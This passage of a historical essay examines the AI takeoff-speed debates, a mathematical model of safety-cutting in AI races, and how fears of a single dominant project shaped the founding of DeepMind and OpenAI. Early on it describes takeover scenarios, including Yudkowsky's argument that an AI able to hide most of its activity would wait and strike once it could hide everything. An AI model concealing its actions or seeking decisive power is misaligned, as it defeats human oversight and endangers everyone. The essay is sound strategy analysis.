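A few months later, Kokotajlo found that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A project with 36 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals who discover one a month. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, mostly through discoveries that everyone can use, the rivals need less than four months to find those ideas. The lead needed for conquest also shrinks, from 30 years to three, but the project now has only about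 a tenth of that. Kokotajlo compared the effect to a strong wind that pushes two cars equally. The car in front gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

His correction supports Christiano where progress is widely shared, but it matters much less if one company does a large part of the important research itself. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 per cent of it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano had conceded that a major world power, unlike a company, might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company doesn't need to fight a government if it can capture one through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He mostly imagined this happening after AIs had taken control of the company, which wouldn't help a careful project.

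### Whether smooth progress has smooth effects

Yudkowsky had disputed an earlier step in the argument. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published commentary and debate on *Takeoff speeds*, he agreed that every powerful AI will have precursors but denied that they must have a proportionate effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait, and to strike once it can hide everything. He added that regulation would keep many useful AIs out of the economy, so economic growth might remain ordinary until the day everyone died.

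His main example was evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent technology, so a small change could make an enormous difference. Companies do try to make AI useful, he argued, so they should find such easy improvements along the way. Alexander saw merit in both sides, but the exchange convinced him that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight.

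Christiano's reviewer suggested a way for progress to be continuous and still surprise people. Suppose AI ability follows a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply towards a fixed date. A better method of self-improvement might follow a second hyperbola that starts lower but climbs towards an earlier date. When the second curve overtakes the first, the rate of growth jumps even though ability itself rises continuously, and AI is now on course for that earlier date, much sooner than anyone had calculated.

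*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the view that a small team could build superintelligence. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He instead expects it to come from a different kind of AI, closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain. He thinks that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, and that something like one consumer graphics chip will be enough to train a human-level version. He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea by pointing out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases.

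Byrnes's scenario would be a poor basis for the single-project strategy, even though it would give one team a sudden lead. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known, and the project would have to stop all of them. The project would also have almost no time between noticing that its system was important and having to control a superintelligence.

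### Many developers and no one in charge

Alexander describes a serious drawback of a gradual takeoff. It gives people time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but leaves the outcome to the usual economic and political competition, with no single point of control. Halting one project is easier than halting a worldwide industry that makes money for its owners at every step. A commenter on *Takeoff speeds* added that an aligned AI in a fast takeoff only has to overcome human opposition, while in a slow one it may have to compete with unaligned superintelligences already at work. Christiano agreed that neither case is simply easier. He also wrote that the lack of any pressure to solve alignment makes the institutional problem "vastly harder", even if it does much less harm to the science.

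The reviewer, who leans towards Yudkowsky, traced much of the disagreement to differing views of how people learn. Those who expect a slow takeoff mostly want to reproduce problems in the laboratory and improve their methods by trial and error. This works if systems much like the final one exist for long enough beforehand. Those who expect a fast takeoff put more trust in theory, because they think the worst problems will appear too late for experiments.

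The camps also respond differently to uncertainty. The reviewer had some sympathy with Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but answered that an oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more efficient. On that reasoning, uncertainty is a reason to stop and think, and it hardly supports a plan that needs one small team, working in secret, to succeed on its first attempt.

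Yudkowsky objected to one part of the review. He wrote that he didn't believe anyone could solve alignment on paper either, which was why he advised making people more intelligent first.

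## Whether a race among many developers was foreseeable

Paul Christiano was writing in 2022, when several large companies were already competing to build AGI, so he needed little foresight to say that AI would not come from one small project. A fair judgement of the planners depends on what people had published while the plans were being made. Before 2015, many writers said that a race was possible, but they disagreed about whether it was likely. Hardly anyone described the race that followed, in which companies spent enormous sums on computing power.

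### Early warnings about competition

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He didn't think governments could prevent it, even if all of them understood the threat and were "in deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

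Seven years before MIRI existed, Vinge also saw that competition would work against safety. Other writers had suggested building strict rules into a superhuman machine. He answered that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous models.

Wei Dai recalls in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that reading the essay as a student left him with far too high an opinion of humanity. He expected whole academic disciplines to form around choosing a route to superintelligence. None did, and a handful of people wrote most of the later work on AI races. Several of them worked for MIRI or regularly argued with it.

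In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) assumed that developers would compete. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single developer doesn't cooperate, and he considered such strategies impossible. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate but can work even if a few don't. His example was a law requiring researchers to report how they keep their AIs friendly. A local strategy needs only enough money and talent in one place. He thought it would be hard to raise a hundred million dollars for a project, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change.

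Yudkowsky argued that the technology determines which of these strategies can work. If a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones, it is enough for most developers to be careful. But the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence might gain a decisive advantage, as humans did when they became slightly more intelligent than chimpanzees. Somebody would then have to build a Friendly AI on the first try, "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard". Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable case, so he favoured the local strategy. He also thought humanity would be doomed if one bad AI could destroy it and no good AI could stop people from building more, because someone would eventually build a bad one.

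He wrote that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs friendly, and the technical work would still have been useful. This was a reasonable hedge for the research. But in the same chapter he warned that a majoritarian strategy takes decades and that one person's whole life isn't enough for it, so anyone who waited to see whether AI would progress gradually would start the political work too late. MIRI did not make political work its priority until 2023.

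By 2009, competition was already a familiar argument against regulating AI. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) reported that several authors had called for regulation to slow AI down. Opponents replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds.

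### Whether anyone would pull far ahead

People who expected many developers to race could still disagree about how the race would end. Yudkowsky's plan assumed that one developer would finish far ahead of the others. Whether that would happen was the main question in the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

In November 2008, Robin Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool that makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to reveal itself only when it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and offered Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could improve the tools used to improve computers, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse,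 video conferencing and linked text. The team had an excellent head start, but its tools never made it extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson then listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap shrinks when information leaks, when rivals share technical standards, and when firms need one another's products. Adding competitors also narrows the gap between the best and the second best. He thought the transitions to farming and industry had been less lopsided than earlier ones because ideas had begun to leak more easily, and he expected that to continue. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added conditions of his own, giving most weight to how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. An AI that rewrites itself can do this very quickly, which he thought made Engelbart's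 case a poor guide.

In a later comment, Yudkowsky described three ways progress might go. It might be smooth enough that no competitor can dominate, even if they share nothing. It might be steeper, so that one competitor dominates if they all keep secrets but none does if they share. Or it might contain cliffs, where one member of a group that shared all its work until yesterday can make the next discovery today and take over the world. He put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third.

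Hanson accused Yudkowsky of treating a technology as a total war. Such a war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", so people who talk loosely about an AI race could bring one about. He preferred to imagine firms that seek profits for their shareholders and come to depend on one another. He also pointed to a "vast graveyard" of wasteful government projects whose backers believed their region must win some technological race. Yudkowsky answered that the technology was winner-take-all regardless of anyone's attitude, and that escaping the situation would take a special effort that might fail.

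The economist James Miller, who contributed a guest post to the debate, thought a race very likely. He expected governments to spend trillions on Manhattan Projects once cheap human-level software was plainly coming. In his view, the American and Chinese militaries would both prefer that everyone slow down and make the software safe, but each would do better by taking "huge chances" whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try, but doubted it because China was growing so fast. Hanson replied, "There need not be a 'race' to 'win.'"

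In 2008 Hanson, an informed sceptic, doubted that a race was inevitable and that any one developer would pull far ahead in it. His view on the second point was close to Christiano's later one, and Yudkowsky had read it in detail years before MIRI adopted its 2017 strategy. Hanson had not proved his view, since his evidence was one failed laboratory and a general pattern in economic history, and Yudkowsky had a serious reason to think that a machine able to redesign itself would break the pattern. But the planners knew that their plan depended on a disputed forecast.

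Three years later the argument for a race had become more specific. Shulman (then at MIRI) and Armstrong outlined a paper in 2011 on what they called an AI arms race between states. They thought that drones and other automated weapons would not upset the balance of power, because a country slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons. They were more worried about AI that speeds up research. A state that had such AI even a few months before its rivals might end up many generations of technology ahead and be able to disarm them. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, which suggested that leads of this length were realistic.

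Shulman and Armstrong thought that humanity could very probably avoid an accident if it had plenty of time and one central, careful effort, but that a race might not allow this. Every competitor would have a reason to trade some safety for speed, because the winner would get the benefits of being first while all of humanity would bear the risk of a disaster. They added that the states with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be the most likely to take the lead.

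Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would probably leave one project in front, while a slow one could have several projects under way at once, and he spent a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes, in which no single power is in charge. The book's discussion of AI races was widely available by the time MIRI published its strategy in 2017.

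### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the worry about safety into a mathematical model. MIRI announced the paper to its readers and noted that Shulman had contributed while a research fellow there.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI works, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

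The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *d*, which leaves it with a chance of success just under *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to *d*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, or complete safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

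With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can keep its safety no higher than 0.2, so the race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the enmity falls to a half, the same lead allows safety of 0.4. The second team could still win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it has nothing to gain. Halving the enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 80 per cent to 60 per cent without changing either team's technical ability.

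To find the risk in general, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by taking risks. They compared races in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2, where the gap between the most and least capable possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

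| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

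Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger in their model. The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut its precautions. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity between teams is low and risk-taking matters more than capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep what they know secret in some situations and share it in others, but warned that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

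The model shows how a race can push developers who all understand the danger into taking risks that none of them wants, but it assumes a race from the start, so it can't show how likely one is. It also leaves out much that the single-project planners cared about. The game ends when the first AI is switched on, so nobody has to stop later developers, and all the teams estimate the risk correctly. Real developers who underestimate the risk would cut their precautions further than the model predicts.

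### Who would race, and with what

Most of these writers expected the race to be between states. In the 2008 debate, Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood what was at stake would leave the technology to a private firm. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online essay that draws on Shulman's work, predicts that the American military would eventually confiscate the project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", unless it was already secretly ahead of them. The essay allows exceptions for a takeoff so sudden that nobody expects it, developers who stay hidden, and developers who move to a country where no one can take the project from them.

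Companies received less attention. When Shulman and Armstrong posted their outline, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race was worth considering too, since IBM was involved in a project to simulate the brain. A commenter on *Google may be trying to take over the world* noticed that Yudkowsky's 2013 report on intelligence explosions named only one organisation that might start one, Google. The commenter added that Google co-founder Larry Page had been saying for years that the ultimate search engine would need true artificial intelligence. The evidence of commercial interest was public, but few people built a strategy around it.

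They had even less to say about developers competing for computing power. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and he expected the software to need machines considerably more powerful than a brain. But he assumed hardware would improve for everyone. Shulman and Armstrong discussed computing power mainly as a way to run an AI faster or make many copies of it, which would leave people unable to supervise it. They also thought an AI arms-control treaty would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one, because AI research needs only skilled researchers and computers, not rare materials or large specialised plants. Inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines all over a country. Their picture of a technology that almost any office could develop fits poorly with an industry that trains its best systems in a few enormous data centres.

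Miller came closest to foreseeing a race among many developers. He argued that better hardware can make up for worse software, so the first human-level program might run on machines worth billions of dollars. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for the thousand hours it needed to prove that its program worked. He expected many firms and rich individuals to try it for the prestige, even at a large loss, and thought that the prospect of cheap copies would change the world years before the copies arrived. He also observed that a firm with a worse design could still raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to make a profit eventually. Together, these remarks roughly describe what happened later. But Miller made them in passing in 2008 and still expected governments to provide the really large sums, and nobody in the debate developed his ideas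 further.

The planners neglected hardware because they thought ideas mattered more. Yudkowsky's standard for a serious local effort in 2006 was a hundred million dollars, and he didn't suggest that a rival with a hundred times as much would win simply by buying more machines. Steven Byrnes still thought in 2025 that ideas mattered more than hardware. A small group can hope to be first to a decisive idea and keep it quiet, but if success depends on a vast number of chips, a small charity can neither afford them nor hide them. Of everything the planners failed to foresee, the importance of hardware did the most damage to their plan. It is also the hardest failure to blame them for, since their critics at the time hadn't foreseen it either.

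### Wanting one project because of the race

MIRI's defenders can reply that the race was the whole reason for the plan. A participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, who entered the field after reading Yudkowsky's essays around 2011, remembers thinking that AI research was speeding up and nobody could stop it. As the participant recalls, the task was to prepare the theory so that when the field came close to AGI, somebody could turn its methods into a minimal AGI able to shut AI research down. The participant now sees many important flaws in this plan. Shulman and Armstrong similarly suggested in 2011 that whichever powers gained a decisive advantage from early AI might use it to enforce safety rules on everyone and then "go slow".

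The texts support this defence. Yudkowsky considered competitors in his 2006 chapter. The race model also gives some support to a single project. Risk usually falls as the number of teams falls, and the most helpful step Armstrong and colleagues could suggest for reducing it was to encourage groups to merge. The result about information even gives some support to MIRI's secrecy.

But merging two projects removes a competitor, whereas founding a careful one adds a competitor. Under the table's assumptions of full enmity and known capabilities, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 53 per cent. The new team might be more careful than the others, but if it refuses to give up any safety, at full enmity it wins only if its capability is ahead by at least 1, which is as much as a rival can gain by abandoning every precaution. If all the teams draw their capabilities from the same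 range, a given team will have such a lead one time in eight when there are two teams and one time in 160 when there are five.

One possible way out for the planners was to be much better than everyone else, or to be first to reach one of Yudkowsky's cliffs, where a small lead turns into an enormous one. The model's random draw does not allow for a team with a decisive insight that nobody else has. This way out depends entirely on Yudkowsky's forecast, which Hanson disputed in 2008 and Christiano later.

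The other option was to reduce the enmity between rivals, because a careful project needs only a small lead if its rivals don't much mind who wins. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had gone to "tremendous lengths" to avoid conflict over which AI people should build, and that coherent extrapolated volition was part of the effort. People who disagree with a project's politics have less reason to beat it if it promises to work out what all of humanity would want than if it announces that it will impose libertarianism or social democracy. He expected altruistic projects that thought in these terms to cooperate more easily.

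In the model this could help a great deal. At half enmity a fully careful team needs a lead of only 0.5, and in a two-team race it would have that lead more than a quarter of the time. But rivals have to believe the promise. Yudkowsky had remarked in the same debate that AI projects with different values were less likely to share their work than Engelbart had been to share the mouse with fellow scientists. MIRI's later plan also made the promise harder to believe, because a rival would have more to lose by coming second to a task AGI under its operators' control than to a CEV sovereign.

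Yudkowsky also wanted a single winner for a reason largely unrelated to how the race would be run. He told Hanson that he found a future with no central authority "obviously abhorrent". He thought that powers able to attack one another would waste vast resources on defence, and that nobody could stop a sadist from tormenting simulated people in private. He was willing to reach a central authority by other routes. If minds turned out not to improve themselves fast enough for one to take over, he would try to get copied human minds to live under a shared constitution with majority control. He had thought of this fallback by 2008, but it applied only to a world of uploaded minds and did not address a race between ordinary companies and states.

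Expecting a race therefore supports the single-project strategy only if one also believes that one project can get far ahead. Arguments that MIRI's own researchers had helped write gave planners who expected a close race good reason to put more work into mergers, agreements and trust between developers. These all need other people's cooperation, and Yudkowsky had set such strategies aside in 2006 because he thought a local effort was much easier to arrange.

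## Whether the single-project idea helped to start the race

Founding a careful project adds a competitor and may also give other people a reason to found their own. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that MIRI's plan "predictably inspired" DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. If so, the plan helped to create the competitors that made it unworkable. There is good evidence that fear of a single dominant project led to OpenAI's founding, but much less evidence that MIRI's plan led to DeepMind's.

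### How DeepMind began

Dai relies on an article about Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg came to the idea of AGI through a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai searched online for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction but couldn't find them.

The early money mattered. According to *Book review*, a post about a history of DeepMind, Thiel was happy to invest in 2010 partly because so few others believed in AI. By late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and, to the reviewer's surprise, too mainstream.

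Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started, but that doesn't mean his plan for a Friendly AI did. As Steven Byrnes pointed out in reply to Dai, Yudkowsky didn't yet believe in 2000 that AI was dangerous, so Legg can't have got the idea from the talk that a careful project had to finish before the careless ones.

Byrnes thinks Dai conflates two of Yudkowsky's decisions, one to try to build a Friendly AI and the other to tell people loudly how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. Byrnes doubts that the first sped up the race much. He would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, since DeepMind's research went in a very different direction. He thinks the publicity probably did bring superintelligence closer, though it also helped to create the field of alignment. He has mixed feelings about the publicity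 but leans towards approving, because he thinks people should generally hear about threats to their lives. He also notes that in 2004 Dai himself recommended publicising the dangers.

The evidence about Hassabis fits Byrnes's guess. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), the history that the post reviews, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and on his rivals and detractors. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", though he shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. He could have reached the idea without MIRI, since his models were the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where a gifted boy trains in secret for a war with aliens.

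But the introduction to Thiel, which Byrnes counts as publicity, doesn't fit his division well. Introducing a company to an investor helps the company to build AGI but doesn't warn anyone, so a duty to tell people about danger can't justify it. Yudkowsky may have hoped that DeepMind would become the careful project, which would give Dai a direct link between the plan and the race, but this is speculation without a record of Yudkowsky's reasons.

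### The hope of a single laboratory

Hassabis wanted to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers together in one team. He imagined elite scientists working on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. The idea came up in conversation from time to time, but nothing in Mallaby's account suggests that it ever became a detailed plan. London gave DeepMind an advantage in recruiting. Hassabis recalled in Ahmed (2026), *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, that American companies were overlooking the talent there, and that he had expected to have the field to himself for four or five years.

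Scientists and computers cost more than DeepMind could raise alone, and in 2014 it sold itself to Google. Facebook had offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, an early investor, also tried to buy the company and failed. *Book review* says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise computing power.

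The sale weakened any claim that DeepMind would build AGI on everyone's behalf, because Google now owned whatever the lab built. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Hassabis and Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go, but Google kept it.

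In 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI before the end of the year. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed that Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard to double-cross him. Mallaby adds that people who believed in the singleton saw OpenAI's founding as "the Fall", in the biblical sense.

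### What OpenAI's founders feared

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI after spending weeks discussing who might end up controlling AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said in court that OpenAI would not exist without his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for caring more about human beings than about an AI that might have feelings.

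Much of this was known before the trial, which added private messages from OpenAI's first years and testimony about them. These show how formidable DeepMind seemed. AI Directory describes a 2016 email in which Musk called DeepMind the Super Bowl and OpenAI the Puppy Bowl, a television parody of the game with puppies as players. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, remembered a dinner at which Musk asked whether Hassabis was evil. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified of the Google AI genius* quotes an email in which Musk complained that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight" to DeepMind and would only fall further behind. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.

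By 2017, the founders had decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted to control it. In the most revealing message, sent that year, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, warned him that a structure that let one person control OpenAI could produce the same "AGI dictatorship" they feared from their competitors. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. They had started OpenAI to stop Hassabis and Google from controlling it, and within two years they were arguing over whether one of them should.

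There are reasons not to take the founders' stated motives entirely at face value. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind less than two years before he helped to found its rival, and Mallaby thinks that if Musk couldn't build AI himself, he wanted nobody to build it. In court, each side said it had wanted AGI to benefit humanity and accused the other of trying to control it, ABC News reports. Both were describing events from a decade earlier, in a lawsuit over a very valuable company. The emails are better evidence because their writers weren't addressing a jury, but they too date from after the founding. The verdict doesn't settle the question of motives because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

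Still, the fear of an AGI dictatorship depends on the belief that whoever builds AGI first may gain power over everyone else. The single-project planners shared this belief and concluded that the first project had to be careful, while OpenAI's founders concluded that there had to be more than one project. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified in court to a milder version of this belief, that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. Someone who agreed with Robin Hanson that useful advances would spread quickly among many firms would have had far less reason to build a counterweight to DeepMind.

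To act as a counterweight to another AI developer, OpenAI had to operate on roughly the same scale. *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial fears an AGI arms race* says that OpenAI needed much more computing power than it had expected, and that only investors who wanted a profit would pay for it. The founders' fear of one organisation controlling AGI therefore pushed them to seek capital, which broke up the team and, according to the article, created today's arms race.

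People worried about AI safety kept founding competing labs. Mallaby told Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that the early talks about OpenAI were all about being safer than DeepMind, "like a competitive safety thing". People who thought OpenAI wasn't safe enough then left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had spoken of his terror of AI since 2012, started xAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reports that the judge at a hearing called it "ironic" for him to be creating a company in the same field despite the risks.

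### Yudkowsky's version

In his 2017 document on adequate projects, Yudkowsky blamed Musk for the arms race that ended Hassabis's attempt to secure a lead, and wrote that Musk had "probably got us all killed". The trial evidence partly supports this, since it shows that DeepMind's rivals thought it was far ahead. But Yudkowsky also wrote that DeepMind would need to keep more of its research private to preserve its advantages. OpenAI's founding may have ended DeepMind's lead, but by Yudkowsky's own standards DeepMind could not yet have used that lead safely.

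In the same document, Yudkowsky described a single leading project that good researchers join and that nobody thinks it wise to compete with. He warned that it would be extremely difficult to create one with trustworthy leaders, and that failed attempts might produce "still worse competitors". DeepMind, which hoped to gather everyone in one place, was roughly such an attempt, and Musk's response was a foreseeable way for it to fail. If one laboratory is to build AGI for all humanity, outsiders have to trust its leaders and its owner, and Musk didn't trust DeepMind's.

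Yudkowsky's advice to a rich donor would also have added a competitor. He wrote that to get a serious contender out of OpenAI, he would start by founding a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass screening. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI for their own reasons and added another company to the race.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI tried to make up for part of the damage in its 2018 Charter. The Charter expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

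The clause is meant to restore a single project at the end of a race among several. Developers could compete for years, then join whichever of them got close first. The leader would gain staff and computing power, and with less risk of being overtaken, it would have less reason to cut its precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the race supports mergers for much the same reason.

The promise had obvious weaknesses. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and what its chances were, and OpenAI was founded because its founders distrusted the leading candidate. No other company had to do the same in return. The clause also works best when one project is clearly in front. In a close race, where a merger would help most, each laboratory can say that the other isn't ahead. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities,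 on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI would therefore keep racing until the clause was triggered.

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) compared them with the Charter and found no mention of stepping aside for anyone. In the new principles, OpenAI describes itself as a much larger force in the world than it was a few years earlier, and pledges to be open about when and how its principles may change. It was easier for OpenAI to promise to give up the race in 2018, when it had far less to lose and investors had not yet paid for a company that intends to win.

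DeepMind's hope has fared no better. In April 2026 Hassabis said in London that DeepMind was now "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories, and he asked for more international cooperation on safety. Mallaby says that Hassabis has long advocated an international body for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and The Wire's *No, the people who are building AI don't know what they are doing* counts that idea among the failed attempts to govern the technology. In August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google's next large model was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. In *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, Sen (2026) reports that employees told Fortune that power was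 moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Several had resigned in protest at an April deal that lets the American military use Google's technology. Musk had reason to worry that a corporation would end up in control of DeepMind's work, whatever his other motives.

### Whether the race would have come anyway

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, and the commercial evidence supports him. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, was attracting large investments before OpenAI existed. Facebook and Google were bidding against each other for DeepMind by early 2014, and more than a year earlier Thiel had found AI too mainstream to interest him. Microsoft could hardly have ignored a technology that Google dominated. Even if nobody had worried about singletons, these companies would still have competed to build better search engines,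 translators and assistants.

That would not necessarily have been a race to AGI. The people with the most money were slow to see what AI might become. Zuckerberg ranked it alongside 3D printing, and *Book review* describes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as rather short-sighted about it around 2017. DeepMind took AGI seriously but looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 it underestimated the gains from making models bigger. OpenAI, which respected engineers more, went ahead. Without OpenAI, someone else might well have found the same method, but perhaps some years later.

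The commercial race also began with OpenAI, a laboratory founded to be safer than DeepMind. Until late 2022, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in a hurry because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which was founded to be safer than OpenAI, was about to release something similar. Once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him that this was wartime. ChatGPT had shown everyone the profit to be made, and from then on profit alone could keep the race going.

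Some people instead point to competition between the United States and China, which, according to an argument in Mallaby's book, made it almost impossible to stop American companies from racing one another. The reviewer was unconvinced because, by the book's own account, Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer added that states more hostile to each other than these two had reached agreements on nuclear weapons.

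On this evidence, some commercial contest was very likely, but the belief that one project would win probably made the race to AGI start sooner and become more bitter. Yudkowsky did much to spread that belief. By Byrnes's distinction, he is not to blame for provoking rivals by trying to build a Friendly AI, but in practice the case for one careful project was hard to separate from the warning about AI. Ambitious people could take from either one the idea that whoever built AGI first might decide the future. Hanson had objected in 2008 that loose talk of an AI race could cause one.

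Dai also says the plan made it very hard for people who wanted to pause AI to get attention and money. Musk's testimony includes a small example of how that might happen. He told the court that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that same year he helped to found an AI laboratory. Officials have some excuse for discounting warnings about AI from people who are building it. But Obama's reasons for not acting are unknown, and governments also ignored many warnings from people who weren't building AI.

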